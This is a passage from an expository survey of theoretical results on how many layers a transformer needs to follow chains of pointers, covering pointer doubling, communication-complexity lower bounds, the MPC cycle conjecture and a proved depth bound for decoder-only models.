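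The same repair works for every k and gives ⌈log₂ k⌉ + 2 layers, so depth still grows with log k. The published formula rounds down instead of up, so it gives the same number when k is a power of two and one layer fewer otherwise. The repaired formula also fits the networks that Sanford and colleagues trained, in which three-layer models had an error below 1% on two hops but did much worse on three.

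### What the construction assumes

The construction assumes precision of order log N and that each position can apply any function to its list of numbers. Doubling needs little of this freedom, because a position that stores its pointer as a point on the circle can use that point directly as the next query. Replacing the old pointer with the new one is harder, because a standard transformer layer adds its output to the numbers already in the list.

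*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) does the same doubling with attention layers alone. The input lists k tables of n entries, each a permutation, and the network's weights contain k more permutations to apply between them. The input gives each position's pointer explicitly, so the network doesn't have to work it out from repeated tokens. When k is a power of two, one layer combines the tables in the input with those in the weights, and another log₂ k layers do the doubling.

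That version gives each layer a separate block of the list to write in, which avoids overwriting. It also gives every table entry its own coordinate, so the width is kn(3 + log₂ k) for an input of kn tokens. With 16 tables of 100 entries, the width is 11,200 and the input has 1,600 tokens. Doubling therefore doesn't depend on unrestricted functions at each position, but avoiding them this way requires a transformer wider than its input is long.

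Wang and colleagues also use no causal mask. The mask does no harm in the k-hop task because hops never move right, so the computation at a position never depends on the later tokens that the mask hides.

### Why the two-party bounds allow this

The lower bounds for Alice and Bob would give a bound on depth only if the two players, each holding some of the tokens, could run the transformer together with little communication. Suppose Alice holds the tables for the odd steps and Bob holds those for the even steps.

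The two players can compute one layer's output at a single position with little communication. Each head outputs a weighted average over all positions, so each player can add up the contributions of their own tokens. They then only have to share the query, the two partial sums and the total weights, which takes on the order of mHp bits. The two-party bounds therefore apply to single-layer transformers, but deeper transformers require the players to share more, so the argument does not extend to them.

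With more layers, the answer can depend on what every position computed earlier, as the example with position 6 shows. The players therefore have to share the attention at all N positions, which takes on the order of N·mHp bits per layer. Since p is about log N and the input is N tokens of at most about log N bits each, simulating one layer takes at least as many bits as sending the entire input, after which either player could work out the answer alone.

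For n = 2^20 and k = 16, the input is about 34 million tokens long. Even a transformer with one head, a width of 4 and 25 bits per number has mHp = 100 bits, so one layer requires about 3.4 billion bits of communication, while Bob's whole table takes only 21 million. A six-layer transformer is therefore consistent with the two-party results. Alice and Bob could also use doubling, but they would have to send a whole table to join every pointer in one table to a pointer in the other.

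### Several tokens in one position

Plain doubling keeps only one or two pointers at each position. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies how much further L layers can reach if a position may hold information about many tokens. The input is a list of pairs such as "ab" and "bc", in any order, followed by a starting token. The pairs form a chain without loops, so each token has at most one successor. This differs from the k-hop task, where tokens can recur and the most recent match counts.

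The analysis allows two kinds of step, both subject to the causal mask. In layer 1, the second token of each pair copies the first. In every later layer, a position copies everything stored at any earlier position with which it shares a token.

These rules can also link pairs that come in the wrong order for the k-hop task, such as "ab" before "bc". The position of c in "bc" can combine this pair with the earlier "ab" and store a→b→c. The network can later use this stored chain to continue from a, even though the pair "ab" never received the link from b to c.

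A favourable order helps further, because a position can extend its chain at both ends in the same layer. Consider "abbcdecda", which lists ab, bc, de and cd before the starting token a:

1. After layer 1, each pair's second token holds the whole pair.
2. In layer 2, the d in "cd" shares c with the pair "bc" and d with the pair "de", so it picks up both and holds b→c→d→e. The final a picks up "ab".
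3. In layer 3, the final position, which now holds a→b, shares b with the position that holds b→c→d→e. It picks up that chain and reaches e.

Chain length doubles at each layer if every layer joins two chains of equal length, and triples if every layer joins three. Tian and colleagues proved that the final position holds between 2^(L−1) and 3^(L−1) tokens after L layers, provided the list is long enough. When the final position extends its chain in both directions, it also collects tokens from before the starting point, which are not useful. In the tripling case, only about half of the tokens lie ahead. The number of usable hops is at least 2^(L−1) − 1 for any order of the pairs and at most (3^(L−1) − 1)/2 for the best order, so three layers can follow up to four pointers.

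| Layers | Plain doubling | Pairs in any order | Pairs in the best order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 7 | 13 |
| 5 | 8 | 15 | 40 |
| 6 | 16 | 31 | 121 |

Even with the pairs in any order, this method follows more hops than plain doubling does with the same number of layers, because the b in "ab" already holds a complete hop after layer 1, whereas plain doubling has no complete hop until layer 2. The method uses exactly ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers for k hops, which matches the formula that Sanford and colleagues published. Their formula is therefore right for every k on lists of this kind, although their proof doesn't establish this.

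The upper limit applies only to networks that pass information by these two kinds of matching, and a transformer could use others. The construction is also extremely wide, because it reserves at least 2(N + 1)(3^L + 1) coordinates for each distinct token, or 560 for a nine-token input and three layers. A position that wide could hold the entire input, so depth would no longer be a limit if the functions were unrestricted. The result describes how quickly matching can spread information through a sequence, but it doesn't show that a small transformer can go faster than plain doubling.

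Tian and colleagues' experiments with trained three-layer transformers fit the analysis fairly well. On three-hop problems, test accuracy was 11.9% at width 128, 72.2% at 256 and 99.6% at 512. It fell to 46.1% on four-hop problems, which according to the analysis should be solvable only for some orders, and to 25.1% on five-hop problems, which should be unsolvable. Some of the remaining correct answers may be guesses among the tokens in the list.

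### Graph connectivity and looped transformers

A vertex in a general graph can have several edges leaving it, so there is no single pointer to copy, as there is in a pointer table. The graph connectivity problem asks whether a path leads from vertex s to vertex t. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) showed that transformers can solve it by a form of doubling, with a number of layers that grows with log n for a graph with n vertices.

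Their network stores a yes-or-no value for every pair of vertices. Let B_ℓ(i, j) be true if there is a path of at most 2^ℓ edges from i to j. The starting values B_0 come directly from the input, which lists for every pair whether there is an edge, and every vertex also counts as connected to itself. The doubling step is then

B_{ℓ+1}(i, j) is true if B_ℓ(i, v) and B_ℓ(v, j) are both true for some vertex v.

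Each step takes two layers. The first checks every triple (i, v, j), and the second checks, for every pair (i, j), whether any of its triples passed. Since B_ℓ covers all paths up to a given length, lengths that are not powers of two don't require a second pointer. After ⌈log₂ n⌉ steps, the table covers every relevant path.

The two layers use the same weights each time they run. This makes the network a looped transformer, which repeats a block of layers as often as the input requires, so one set of weights can handle graphs of any size. Reusing the weights makes overwriting a more serious problem, because each pass has to read its data from the same place and has no unused space to write in. Merrill and Sabharwal show explicitly how the layers can erase old values before the next pass.

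For a graph with n vertices, the network uses 17 layers for preparation, two for each of the ⌈log₂ n⌉ doubling steps, and one to read off the answer, for a total of 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉. So 32 layers are enough for 128 vertices, and 80 are enough for about 2.1 billion. Most of the preparation layers compute which pair or triple each position represents.

The main obstacle is input length rather than depth. The network needs a separate position for every triple of vertices, so a graph with n vertices requires n³ blank padding tokens. That is about 2.1 million tokens for 128 vertices and about 10^28 for 2.1 billion. Some of the heads must also work without a causal mask, so this is not a standard decoder-only transformer. Following a single chain of pointers takes much less computation, because doubling needs no padding and only one lookup per position in each layer.

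Sanford and colleagues solved connectivity without padding by adapting an algorithm from Massively Parallel Computation (MPC), a model of distributed computing in which many machines with small memories exchange messages in synchronized rounds. They proved that a transformer with R + 1 layers can simulate any deterministic MPC protocol with R rounds, as long as the transformer's width is somewhat more than the fourth power of a machine's memory. Applying this result to a known MPC algorithm gives a transformer that finds the connected components of an undirected graph with on the order of log D layers, where D is the largest distance between two connected vertices. Its width can be an arbitrarily small fixed positive power of N. They also proved that MPC protocols can simulate transformers, and they based their conditional argument that the k-hop task needs on the order of log k layers on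 this second result.

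## One-layer impossibility and the conditional case for logarithmic depth

A one-layer transformer can't reliably answer a one-hop or two-hop question unless its size grows about as fast as the number of facts in the prompt. The proofs don't depend on any unproved assumptions. For deeper transformers, Sanford and colleagues showed that k hops take on the order of log k layers, which matches pointer doubling. But that proof assumes a conjecture about parallel computers, and it covers only chains whose length grows with the input.

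### Two functions in one layer

Peng and colleagues treated the question about the profession of John's mother as a composition of two functions. The function g gives each person's mother, and the function f gives each mother's profession. Both have n entries. The prompt ends with a name x, and the layer must output f(g(x)) at the position of x. Each of the layer's H heads outputs d numbers of p bits (in most models, d is the width divided by H). Peng and colleagues proved that if

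H(d + 1)p < n log n,

the layer gives a wrong answer for some choice of functions and name.

The proof uses a communication game with three players. Faye knows f, Grace knows g, and all three players know the name x. Faye and Grace can each send Xavier a message but can't talk to each other, and Xavier must compute f(g(x)). Grace's message can be any length, so we can assume she sends g(x). Xavier then needs only one entry of Faye's table, but Faye doesn't know which one. As with Bob's single message when k = 2, her message must therefore distinguish all n^n possible tables, which takes n log n bits.

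A one-layer transformer would let Faye and Xavier communicate less. As when Alice and Bob run a single layer together, each person only has to add up the contributions of their own tokens. Faye knows x and therefore the query, so she can compute her share by herself. Her share is d + 1 numbers of p bits each for every head, or H(d + 1)p bits in total. If the layer always answered correctly, Xavier could find the answer from this message, so the message would have to contain at least n log n bits.

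Language models with about seven billion parameters commonly have 32 heads per layer, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number. For such a layer, Faye's message is 32 · 129 · 16 = 66,048 bits long, and n log n first exceeds this at n = 5,335. The prompt would then contain 10,670 facts, or about 64,000 tokens at six tokens per fact.

Let R be the number of bits by which Faye's message falls short of n log n. For random functions, Peng and colleagues proved that the layer is wrong with probability at least R/(3n log n). This bound is close to zero just above the threshold, at n = 5,335, and about 17% at n = 10,000. It never exceeds one third, but their proof gives a stronger bound for very long lists. An error probability e must satisfy 1 + e log n ≥ R/n, so with a million entries per function the same layer must be wrong at least 94% of the time.

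A real layer probably fails on much shorter prompts than the argument requires, because the argument allows the best possible encoding of a table. An attention head can only output weighted sums, which Peng and colleagues describe as a very poor way to encode n separate values.

They also point out that the proof barely uses g. The same reasoning applies to a prompt that lists many people's birthplaces and ends with "where was Einstein born?", if the answer must appear at the last token. That token is a question mark whoever the question is about, so in a single layer its query can't single out Einstein's entry.

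### One hop in one layer

The k-hop task has this difficulty even when k = 1. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a one-layer transformer needs size mHp of at least order N to solve this case, even if the strings use only three symbols.

The proof starts from a communication problem called INDEX. Alice has n bits and Bob has a number i. Alice sends Bob one message, and he must use it to work out her i-th bit. Since she doesn't know i, she has to send n bits.

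To solve this with a transformer, Alice and Bob write a string together. Alice puts her bits in every second position. Bob writes a question mark before bit i and a 0 before each of the others. The string ends with another question mark. If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1, 1 and i = 3, the string is "0100?101?". One hop from the end leads to the token after the earlier question mark, which is Alice's third bit.

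The query at the last position is the same for every i, so Alice can compute her share of each head's output and send it without knowing i. For each head, she sends an m-dimensional weighted average and one total weight, so her whole message takes a small multiple of mHp bits. If the transformer solves the task, Bob can use this message to solve INDEX, so mHp must be at least of order n, which is the same as order N because N = 2n + 1.

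Sanford and colleagues send each number with about 3p bits so that rounding doesn't change the answer. With the 32-head layer above, Alice's message is about 200,000 bits long, so the proof only applies to strings of more than about 400,000 tokens. It needs a longer prompt than the composition proof because each of Alice's entries is one bit, while each entry in Faye's table carries log n bits.

Two layers are enough with one head per layer, constant width, and numbers of order log N bits, so adding the second layer reduces the required size from order N to order log N. Both proofs fail for two layers because Faye and Alice can no longer compute their shares alone. A lower bound for deeper networks needs a communication model in which all parties can communicate simultaneously.

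### Many machines and the two-cycle problem

MPC is such a model, developed to study systems like Google's MapReduce, which spread a large data set over many computers. The input consists of N words of about log N bits each. Every machine has room for s words, where s grows as N raised to a fixed exponent below 1, so no machine can hold the whole input. In each round, a machine computes any function of what it has stored, sends at most s words to other machines and receives at most s. The number of machines can be any fixed power of N. A protocol's complexity is its number of rounds.

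Nobody has found a fast protocol in this model for the basic problem of connectivity in sparse graphs. Researchers usually study a simple case, where the input is a list of N edges in arbitrary order that form either one cycle through N nodes or two separate cycles of N/2 nodes each. The one-versus-two-cycle conjecture is that every MPC protocol needs on the order of log N rounds to tell these cases apart, however many machines it uses (up to a fixed power of N) and however close s comes to N.

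Pointer doubling solves the problem in about log N rounds, and there is a good intuitive reason to think nothing faster exists. A node's neighbourhood looks the same in both graphs out to about N/2 steps along the cycle. A machine may have room for thousands of nodes, but at the start it stores only the names of their direct neighbours. Once every node has stored the cycle for r steps in each direction, the nodes it can contact have also stored r steps, so the next round extends its reach to at most 2r steps. This is not a proof, because a protocol could combine information less directly.

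The intuition depends on machines having to wait a full round for each answer. Charikar, Ma and Tan (2020), in *New lower bounds for Massively Parallel Computation from query complexity*, note that the conjecture fails in an adaptive version of MPC. There, a machine can use each answer to choose its next query within the same round, so it can walk along a long stretch of the cycle.

An ordinary MPC protocol that solved the cycle problem in fewer than order log N rounds would refute the conjecture. Nanongkai and Scquizzato (2020) showed in *Equivalence Classes and Conditional Hardness in Massively Parallel Computations* that such a protocol exists if and only if every problem in the class L can also be solved in fewer than order log N rounds. L contains the problems that a computer can solve with on the order of log N bits of working memory, which is enough to store a few positions in the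 input.

### How MPC machines run a transformer

Sanford and colleagues proved that MPC machines can simulate a transformer with a constant number of rounds per layer. The protocol uses on the order of N² machines, which have different jobs:

- A token machine for each position i stores the list of numbers at that position and computes its queries, keys and values.
- An inner-product machine for each pair of positions (i, j) receives the query from i and the key and value from j. It computes the weight that i gives to j, which is zero if a mask hides j from i.
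- Propagation machines carry messages between the other two. They are necessary because a query has to reach N inner-product machines, but a token machine can send only s words in a round.

The propagation machines form trees in which each machine passes its message to b others. Since a message contains up to a few times mH numbers, the protocol sets b = s/(4mH). A query then reaches all the inner-product machines in t = ⌈log_b N⌉ rounds.

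The answers travel back through the same trees. No machine has room for all N values, so each one combines the messages that it receives. If two branches report averages A₁ and A₂ with total weights Z₁ and Z₂, the machine forwards the total weight Z₁ + Z₂ and the average

(Z₁A₁ + Z₂A₂) / (Z₁ + Z₂).

At the top of the tree, the token machine receives exactly what the attention head would have output and applies the position's own function.

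One layer takes 2t + 3 rounds, including one to distribute the input and one to collect the output. If N = 1,000,000, mH = 100 and s = 40,000, for example, each machine passes messages to 100 others, so t = 3 and a layer takes nine rounds. If s grows as a larger power of N than mH does, then b also grows as a power of N, and t stays constant as the input gets longer. L layers therefore take on the order of L rounds.

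So if the conjecture is true, a transformer of moderate size can't solve the cycle problem with many fewer than log N layers. Sanford and colleagues used this to show that the logarithmic depth of their transformer for graph connectivity is close to optimal. To get a bound for the k-hop task, they had to write the cycle problem as a string.

### From cycles to hops

The edges of the cycle come in an arbitrary order and have no direction. The usual encoding of pointers as pairs won't work, because it requires knowing which pointer the walk will use first. Sanford and colleagues instead write each edge between nodes u and v as nine tokens:

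| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | ★ | u | † | v | u | † | v | ★ | _ |

Suppose a walk coming from the right is on a u. The nearest earlier u is at position 5, so the first hop lands on the † at position 6. The nearest † before that is at position 3, so the second hop lands on the v at position 4. If the walk is on a v instead, the nearest earlier v is at position 7, so the first hop lands on the ★ at position 8. The nearest ★ before that is at position 1, so the second hop lands on the u at position 2. Two hops therefore cross the edge from u to v or from v to u.

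After crossing, the walk has to continue along the node's other edge. The block's nine tokens contain no further copy of the node to the left of where the walk landed, so the next hop leaves the block. The string repeats the whole list of edges many times so that the other edge is available. Going left from any block, the blocks of all the other edges come before the next copy of the same edge, so the walk reaches the node's other edge first and never turns back.

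For a graph with k nodes, the string repeats the list k/2 times and ends with the name of a starting node. A walk of k hops crosses k/2 edges, so it ends where it started if the graph is two cycles of k/2 nodes each, and at the opposite node if the graph is a single cycle. The k-hop answer therefore distinguishes the two cases. MPC machines can write the string in a constant number of rounds, so a shallow transformer for the k-hop task would give a fast protocol for the cycle problem.

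Assuming the conjecture, Sanford and colleagues conclude that any decoder-only transformer that solves the k-hop task needs on the order of log k layers, under two conditions. The number of hops k must grow like N^ξ for some fixed ξ between 0 and 1/2, and mH must grow no faster than k^(1−ε) for some fixed ε above 0. Both conditions come from the reduction:

- The string has 9k²/2 + 1 tokens, so k can't grow faster than √N.
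- The simulation uses about N² machines, and the conjecture only covers protocols whose number of machines is a fixed power of the size of the graph. The graph has k nodes, so N must be at most a fixed power of k.
- The machines' memory must be smaller than the graph, which has k edges. Each machine has to hold several times mH numbers, so mH must stay below k as well.

The result gives no bound for a fixed number of hops, however long the prompt is, or for a number of hops that grows only like log N.

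The corollary is also hard to apply to any particular model. A string of a million tokens has room for the encoding only up to k = 470. In the 32-head layer from above, each position receives 4,096 numbers, so mH is below k only when k exceeds 4,096, which requires a string of more than 75 million tokens. The hidden constant weakens the bound further. If simulating a layer takes at least nine rounds, a requirement of log₂ 470 rounds, which is just under nine, is still consistent with a single layer. The corollary is more informative about how depth grows with k, since it shows that no construction can improve on doubling by more than a constant factor in this range unless the conjecture is false.

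### Fixed depth and logarithmic memory

Comparing transformers with circuits gives a weaker conclusion, but it allows the number of heads and their width to be as large as any fixed power of N. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates bounded by a fixed power of N, where each gate can check whether enough of its inputs are 1. According to Peng and colleagues, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in 2023 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and numbers of order log N bits can only solve problems in TC⁰.

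Peng and colleagues give a simpler argument for a weaker result, that such a transformer can only solve problems in L. To compute one number in the first layer's output, a program can loop over all positions and keep a running sum, which takes a few counters of log N bits. The second layer depends on the first layer's outputs, which are too many to store, so the program recomputes each one when it is needed. Each further layer adds another set of counters and multiplies the running time, but with a fixed number of layers the memory stays of order log N.

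This weaker fact doesn't help with pointer chasing, because a program can follow pointers in logarithmic memory by storing only its current position and the number of hops so far. Peng and colleagues therefore use it for harder tasks, such as derivability, where each state may allow several next steps and the question is whether any sequence of steps leads to the goal. They show that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve this for all input lengths unless L = NL, which would mean that the ability to guess doesn't let a computer with logarithmic memory solve any more problems.

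Proving a limit on pointer chasing requires the sharper result about TC⁰ and a problem that is as hard as anything in L. Nanongkai and Scquizzato state that the one-versus-two-cycle problem is complete for L, so a simple conversion turns any problem in L into an instance of it. The nine-token encoding then turns that instance into a k-hop string in which k grows like √N. If a transformer with a fixed number of layers could solve the k-hop task on all such strings, TC⁰ would contain all of L. Most complexity theorists believe it doesn't, but nobody has proved this.

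TC⁰ allows the number of gates to be any fixed power of N, so the argument applies even to a transformer wider than its input. However, it requires the function at each position to be in TC⁰, as it is for ordinary feed-forward layers, whereas the MPC argument allows any function. The TC⁰ argument rules out a fixed number of layers but doesn't show how fast the depth has to grow, and like the MPC argument, it doesn't apply to short chains.

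### Why nobody has proved the conjecture

Some limits on MPC can be proved without a conjecture. In *Shuffles and Circuits (On Lower Bounds for Modern Parallel Computation)*, Roughgarden, Vassilvitskii and Wang (2018) proved that if each machine receives at most s bits per round, then after r rounds every output bit is a polynomial of degree at most s^r in the input bits. Many natural functions, including the logical OR of N bits, have degree N and so need at least log_s N rounds. This bound holds for any number of machines, but when s = √N it is only two rounds.

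With unlimited machines, log_s N rounds are enough to compute any function, so a better lower bound must use the limit on the number of machines. Roughgarden and colleagues showed that such a bound for a problem in P would settle a famous open question by proving that some problem in P is outside NC¹. P is the class of problems that ordinary computers can solve in a reasonable time. NC¹ is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits with at most a fixed power of N two-input gates and depth on the order of log N.

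Every problem in NC¹ has an MPC protocol with a constant number of rounds, because one round can simulate several levels of a circuit. A gate's value depends on at most two gates one level down, four gates two levels down, and s gates log s levels down. A machine can read those s values and compute all log s levels in a single round. A circuit with c log N levels therefore takes about c log N / log s rounds, which is 2c when s = √N.

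A proof that the cycle problem takes log N rounds would show that the problem is not in NC¹. Because the problem can be solved in polynomial time, this would separate NC¹ from P. Even a proof that the number of rounds must grow with N would be enough to separate them. Schneider and Werthmann (2025), in *Simulations between Massively Parallel Computing and Distributed Computing*, give this as the reason researchers turned to bounds that assume the conjecture.

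The simulation also relates the two conditional arguments about transformers. The cycle problem is in L, so if the cycle conjecture is true, L contains a problem outside NC¹. Because NC¹ contains TC⁰, that problem is also outside TC⁰. The conjecture therefore implies that TC⁰ and L are different, but the converse doesn't obviously hold. The circuit argument thus rests on a safer assumption but reaches a weaker conclusion.

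The same obstacle applies to some transformers. Sanford and colleagues showed that a transformer without a causal mask, given enough blank padding tokens, can simulate an MPC protocol with about one layer per round. An unconditional proof that such transformers need a growing number of layers for some problem in P would therefore also separate NC¹ from P. The simulation needs positions that can attend in both directions, so the obstacle doesn't apply to decoder-only transformers, for which unconditional bounds exist.

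### The conjecture in late 2026

The cycle conjecture appears to still be open. *Improved Massively Parallel Shortest Path Computation* (October 2026) treats it as a standing barrier of order log n rounds for graph problems. It also describes a known way to avoid the barrier by using geometric information. When a graph comes from points in space, protocols can approximate shortest paths in a constant number of rounds. The conjecture is about graphs in which a node's name gives no hint of where it lies, and the arbitrary letters in a k-hop string give no such hint either.

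AI systems proved several major results in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, but the best-known ones don't imply that NC¹ and P are different. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, discusses the proofs by OpenAI and Anthropic that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, and OpenAI's proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Both results limit computations that add and multiply numbers, whereas NC¹ and P concern circuits that work on bits and can use shortcuts that algebra doesn't allow.

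A result from OpenAI's October release is more closely related to the cycle problem. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) discusses the proof that L = RL = BPL, which means random choices don't let a computer with logarithmic memory solve any additional problems. This doesn't settle the conjecture, but it slightly widens the consequences of a fast protocol for the cycle problem. By Nanongkai and Scquizzato's equivalence, such a protocol would now also speed up everything a randomized computer can do with logarithmic memory.

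The link to NC¹ and P used to be a strong reason to expect the conjecture to stay unproved for decades, but it is a weaker one now. Aaronson had not expected a lower bound for matrix multiplication to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP, yet an AI system proved one within weeks of finding the matching algorithm.

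## A proved depth lower bound for decoder-only transformers

Chen and colleagues proved a depth bound for multi-layer transformers that doesn't depend on any conjecture. Their task, L-sequential function composition, chains L lookups, and every lookup after the first also needs an argument that appears only at the end of the prompt. They showed that a decoder-only transformer with L layers gets some prompts of N tokens wrong whenever

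Hdp ≤ N^(2^(−4L)).

As in the one-layer bound, each of the H heads outputs d numbers of p bits, so Hdp measures the transformer's size. With L + 1 layers, a size that grows like a fixed power of log N is enough. The theorem holds for L growing up to roughly as fast as log log N, so it covers any fixed number of layers once the prompt is long enough.

The lower bound is consistent with the construction that follows k pointers in about log k layers. That construction requires each pointer's destination to be available at the pointer's own position, but in this task the pointers depend on the last token.

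### The task and its order in the prompt

The prompt contains L tables, f_1 to f_L, a starting value s, and L − 1 arguments, w_1 to w_{L−1}. The first lookup uses only s, and each later one takes two inputs:

v_1 = f_1(s)

v_{j+1} = f_{j+1}(w_j, v_j).

The answer is v_L. In ordinary language, the arguments could be the relations a question asks about, such as "employer of". The k-hop task leaves out such relations.

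The prompt lists the tables from f_L, the longest, down to f_1, followed by s and a single final token that holds all the arguments. Each table entry takes one token. Since f_{j+1} has an entry for each pair (w_j, v_j), it is longer than f_j by a factor equal to the number of values w_j can take.

Here is a small case with two functions. Let f_1 send 1 to 3, 2 to 1, and 3 to 2, and let f_2 be the following table:

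| | v_1 = 1 | v_1 = 2 | v_1 = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w_1 = 1 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| w_1 = 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

With s = 2, the prompt is "4 6 2 5 1 3 3 1 2 2" followed by w_1. The first six tokens give the values of f_2, the next three give the values of f_1, and the tenth is s. The first lookup gives f_1(2) = 1. With the same first ten tokens, the answer is f_2(1, 1) = 4 if w_1 is 1 and f_2(2, 1) = 5 if w_1 is 2.

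Three layers are enough for this example. The last position copies s in layer 1, looks up f_1(2) in layer 2, and looks up f_2(w_1, 1) in layer 3. For L functions, the same method takes L + 1 layers with one head each. To find the right entry, Chen and colleagues use keys that combine each entry's number in binary with the same string with its bits flipped, so each key has only about 2 log N components. The inner product with the query counts matching bits, and the head scales it so that a single wrong bit lowers the score by at least (log N)². For a million tokens, that is a gap of about 400, so each wrong entry gets at most e^−400 times the weight of the right one.

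### Why pointer doubling fails here

In the example above, the eighth token is the entry f_1(2) = 1. The next lookup is f_2(1, 1) or f_2(2, 1), depending on w_1, but the causal mask prevents the eighth position from ever reading w_1.

The position could store both results, but the number of possibilities multiplies with every step. With ten possible arguments per step, looking three steps ahead would require storing 1,000 results. In the instances that the proof uses, even one argument has far more possible values than a position can store results for. Only the last position has access to the arguments, and the obvious way to use them there is one lookup at a time.

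The difficulty comes from w's position in the prompt. If w came first, every position could copy it in layer 1, and each table entry would then have a definite next pointer. That pointer would go left, since f_{j+1} comes before f_j, so doubling would work even with a causal mask. Repeating the whole prompt would also help, because positions in the second copy could attend to w in the first. A small decoder-only transformer can therefore need more than L layers for one ordering of the same tables and arguments, but only about log L for another.

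An encoder doesn't depend on this order, because every position can read w wherever it stands. Chen and colleagues showed that a small encoder needs at most 2 log₂ L + 1 layers. For long enough prompts with w at the end, the two designs compare as follows:

| Functions | Layers a small decoder-only transformer needs | Layers sufficient for a small encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 16 | 17 | 9 |
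| 64 | 65 | 13 |
| 1,024 | 1,025 | 21 |

Ethan Ewer and colleagues had already found a task that separates the two designs, but their argument assumed that a certain counting problem is hard. The separation by Chen and colleagues needs no such assumption, but it doesn't apply to the k-hop task, where doubling works despite the causal mask.

### Players who forget

The proof replaces the transformer with a game for L + 2 players, who stand in a line in the order of the prompt. The first player holds f_L, the next holds f_{L−1}, and so on down to f_1. After them come a player who holds s and a last player who holds w and must give the answer. The game has L epochs, one for each layer. In each epoch:

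- Every player sends everything they know to all the players before them in the line.
- Each of those players replies, using only this message and what they already knew. The reply can contain at most 2Hdp bits for each token that the asker holds.
- The asker keeps the replies, but the players who replied forget what the asker told them.

Chen and colleagues call this the autoregressive communication model. In it, the players can simulate any L-layer decoder-only transformer. As in the one-layer proofs, each reply contains the replier's share of every head's output, which takes H(d + 1)p bits, or at most 2Hdp, for each of the asker's tokens. The asker adds up the replies and applies the function at each position. So if no strategy lets the players solve a task in L epochs, no L-layer transformer of that size can solve it either. The players' questions may be much longer than a real attention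 head's queries, which strengthens the impossibility result.

The forgetting represents the causal mask. The tokens of f_L come first, so nothing later in the prompt can change what the transformer computes at their positions. Arunachalam, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs*, point out the related restriction that a player can't use a message from one later player when replying to another.

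As in the two-party simulation of a deep transformer, the players may exchange more bits in total than the input contains, but each player receives bits only in proportion to the number of tokens they hold. If two players held equally long tables, the later one could ask for the earlier one's whole table in a single epoch. To prevent this, each table in the hard instances is far longer than everything after it. The players with the long tables then know nearly all of the input but never learn w.

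### The proof for two functions

The case L = 2 contains the main idea. Let K be much larger than Hdp. Suppose f_1 has K^10 entries and w_1 can take K^4 values, so f_2 has K^14 entries. Call the four players F2, F1, S and W after what they hold. The aim is to find two versions of f_2 for which W receives the same messages but the correct answers differ.

1. Consider only K^8 of the possible starting values. In the first epoch, F1's reply to W depends only on f_1 and w_1. List F1's replies for all K^4 values of w_1, and keep only the versions of f_1 that give the most common list. The first epoch then tells W nothing about which of these versions F1 holds.

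2. Choose K of the remaining versions of f_1 so that, between them, they send the K^8 starting values to at least K^9/64 different values of v_1. The most they could reach is K^9. Such a choice must exist, because a collection of tables whose values overlapped too much to allow it would be smaller than the one left by step 1.

3. Now fix everything that F2 sends to the other players in both epochs, for every remaining choice of w_1, s and f_1. Again choose the most common pattern of messages and keep the versions of f_2 that produce it. In the second epoch, F2's reply to W can depend on w_1 and s, but not on f_1, because W has heard the same thing from F1 in every case. This leaves K^4 · K^8 = K^12 replies to fix instead of K^13. The other messages add less, and the total is at most 16Hdp · K^12 bits. At least a fraction 2^(−16Hdp·K^12) of all versions of f_2 therefore remain.

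4. W can't tell these versions apart. If W is always right, they must all agree on every entry that the second lookup can reach. There are at least K^4 · K^9/64 = K^13/64 such entries, and at most a fraction 2^(−K^13/64) of all versions can agree on that many. If K is larger than 1,024 · Hdp, this is less than the fraction that remained after step 3. So two of the remaining versions differ at an entry that the second lookup can reach, and W is wrong for one of them.

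The contradiction comes from the factor of K saved in step 3. F2 can't tailor its reply to f_1 as well, because W learns too little about f_1 in the first epoch to send F2 the right query in the second. If F2 could, it would have K^13 different replies of 2Hdp bits each, enough to describe every reachable entry.

F1 can't do W's job either. F1 knows f_1 from the start and can question F2 in the first epoch, but the replies contain only 2Hdp · K^10 bits about a table with K^14 entries. F1 also doesn't know which value of w_1 will matter.

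### From two functions to L

For more functions, Chen and colleagues repeat this argument one table at a time. They call the structure that they carry from step to step an indistinguishable decomposition. It consists of two collections:

- A collection of versions of the longer tables, f_L down to f_ℓ.
- A collection of versions of the shorter tables, f_{ℓ−1} down to f_1, together with some starting values and all possible arguments.

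By definition, after ℓ epochs, the players that hold s, w and the shorter tables have received the same messages no matter which member of the first collection the other players hold. In the proof for two functions, the first collection contains the versions of f_2 that remain after step 3. The second contains K versions of f_1, K^8 starting values and every value of w_1.

To get from ℓ to ℓ + 1, the proof moves f_ℓ from the first collection to the second:

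1. Choose several versions of f_ℓ that together reach many different values of v_ℓ, along with a large set of versions of the longer tables that can occur with any of them.

2. Keep the messages already fixed for the first ℓ epochs. By assumption, the players after f_ℓ in the line have heard the same messages for all the chosen versions of f_ℓ. The questions they ask in the next epoch therefore can't depend on f_ℓ, and neither can the replies from the players with the longer tables.

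3. Fix these replies to their most common pattern, then do the same for everything that the player with f_ℓ hears. Keep only the versions of the longer tables that fit.

The number of remaining versions of the longer tables and the number of values the walk can reach must both stay large throughout. When only f_L is left in the first collection, the final count is the same as in the proof for two functions. The last player can't distinguish the remaining versions of f_L, but there are too many for all of them to agree on every reachable entry.

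Each epoch lets the last player get past at most one more table. Proving this requires enormous tables, because every table has to be long enough to absorb what the players learned about it in all the earlier epochs. The exponents in the formulas for the table lengths grow roughly eightfold with each extra layer.

### How long the prompt has to be

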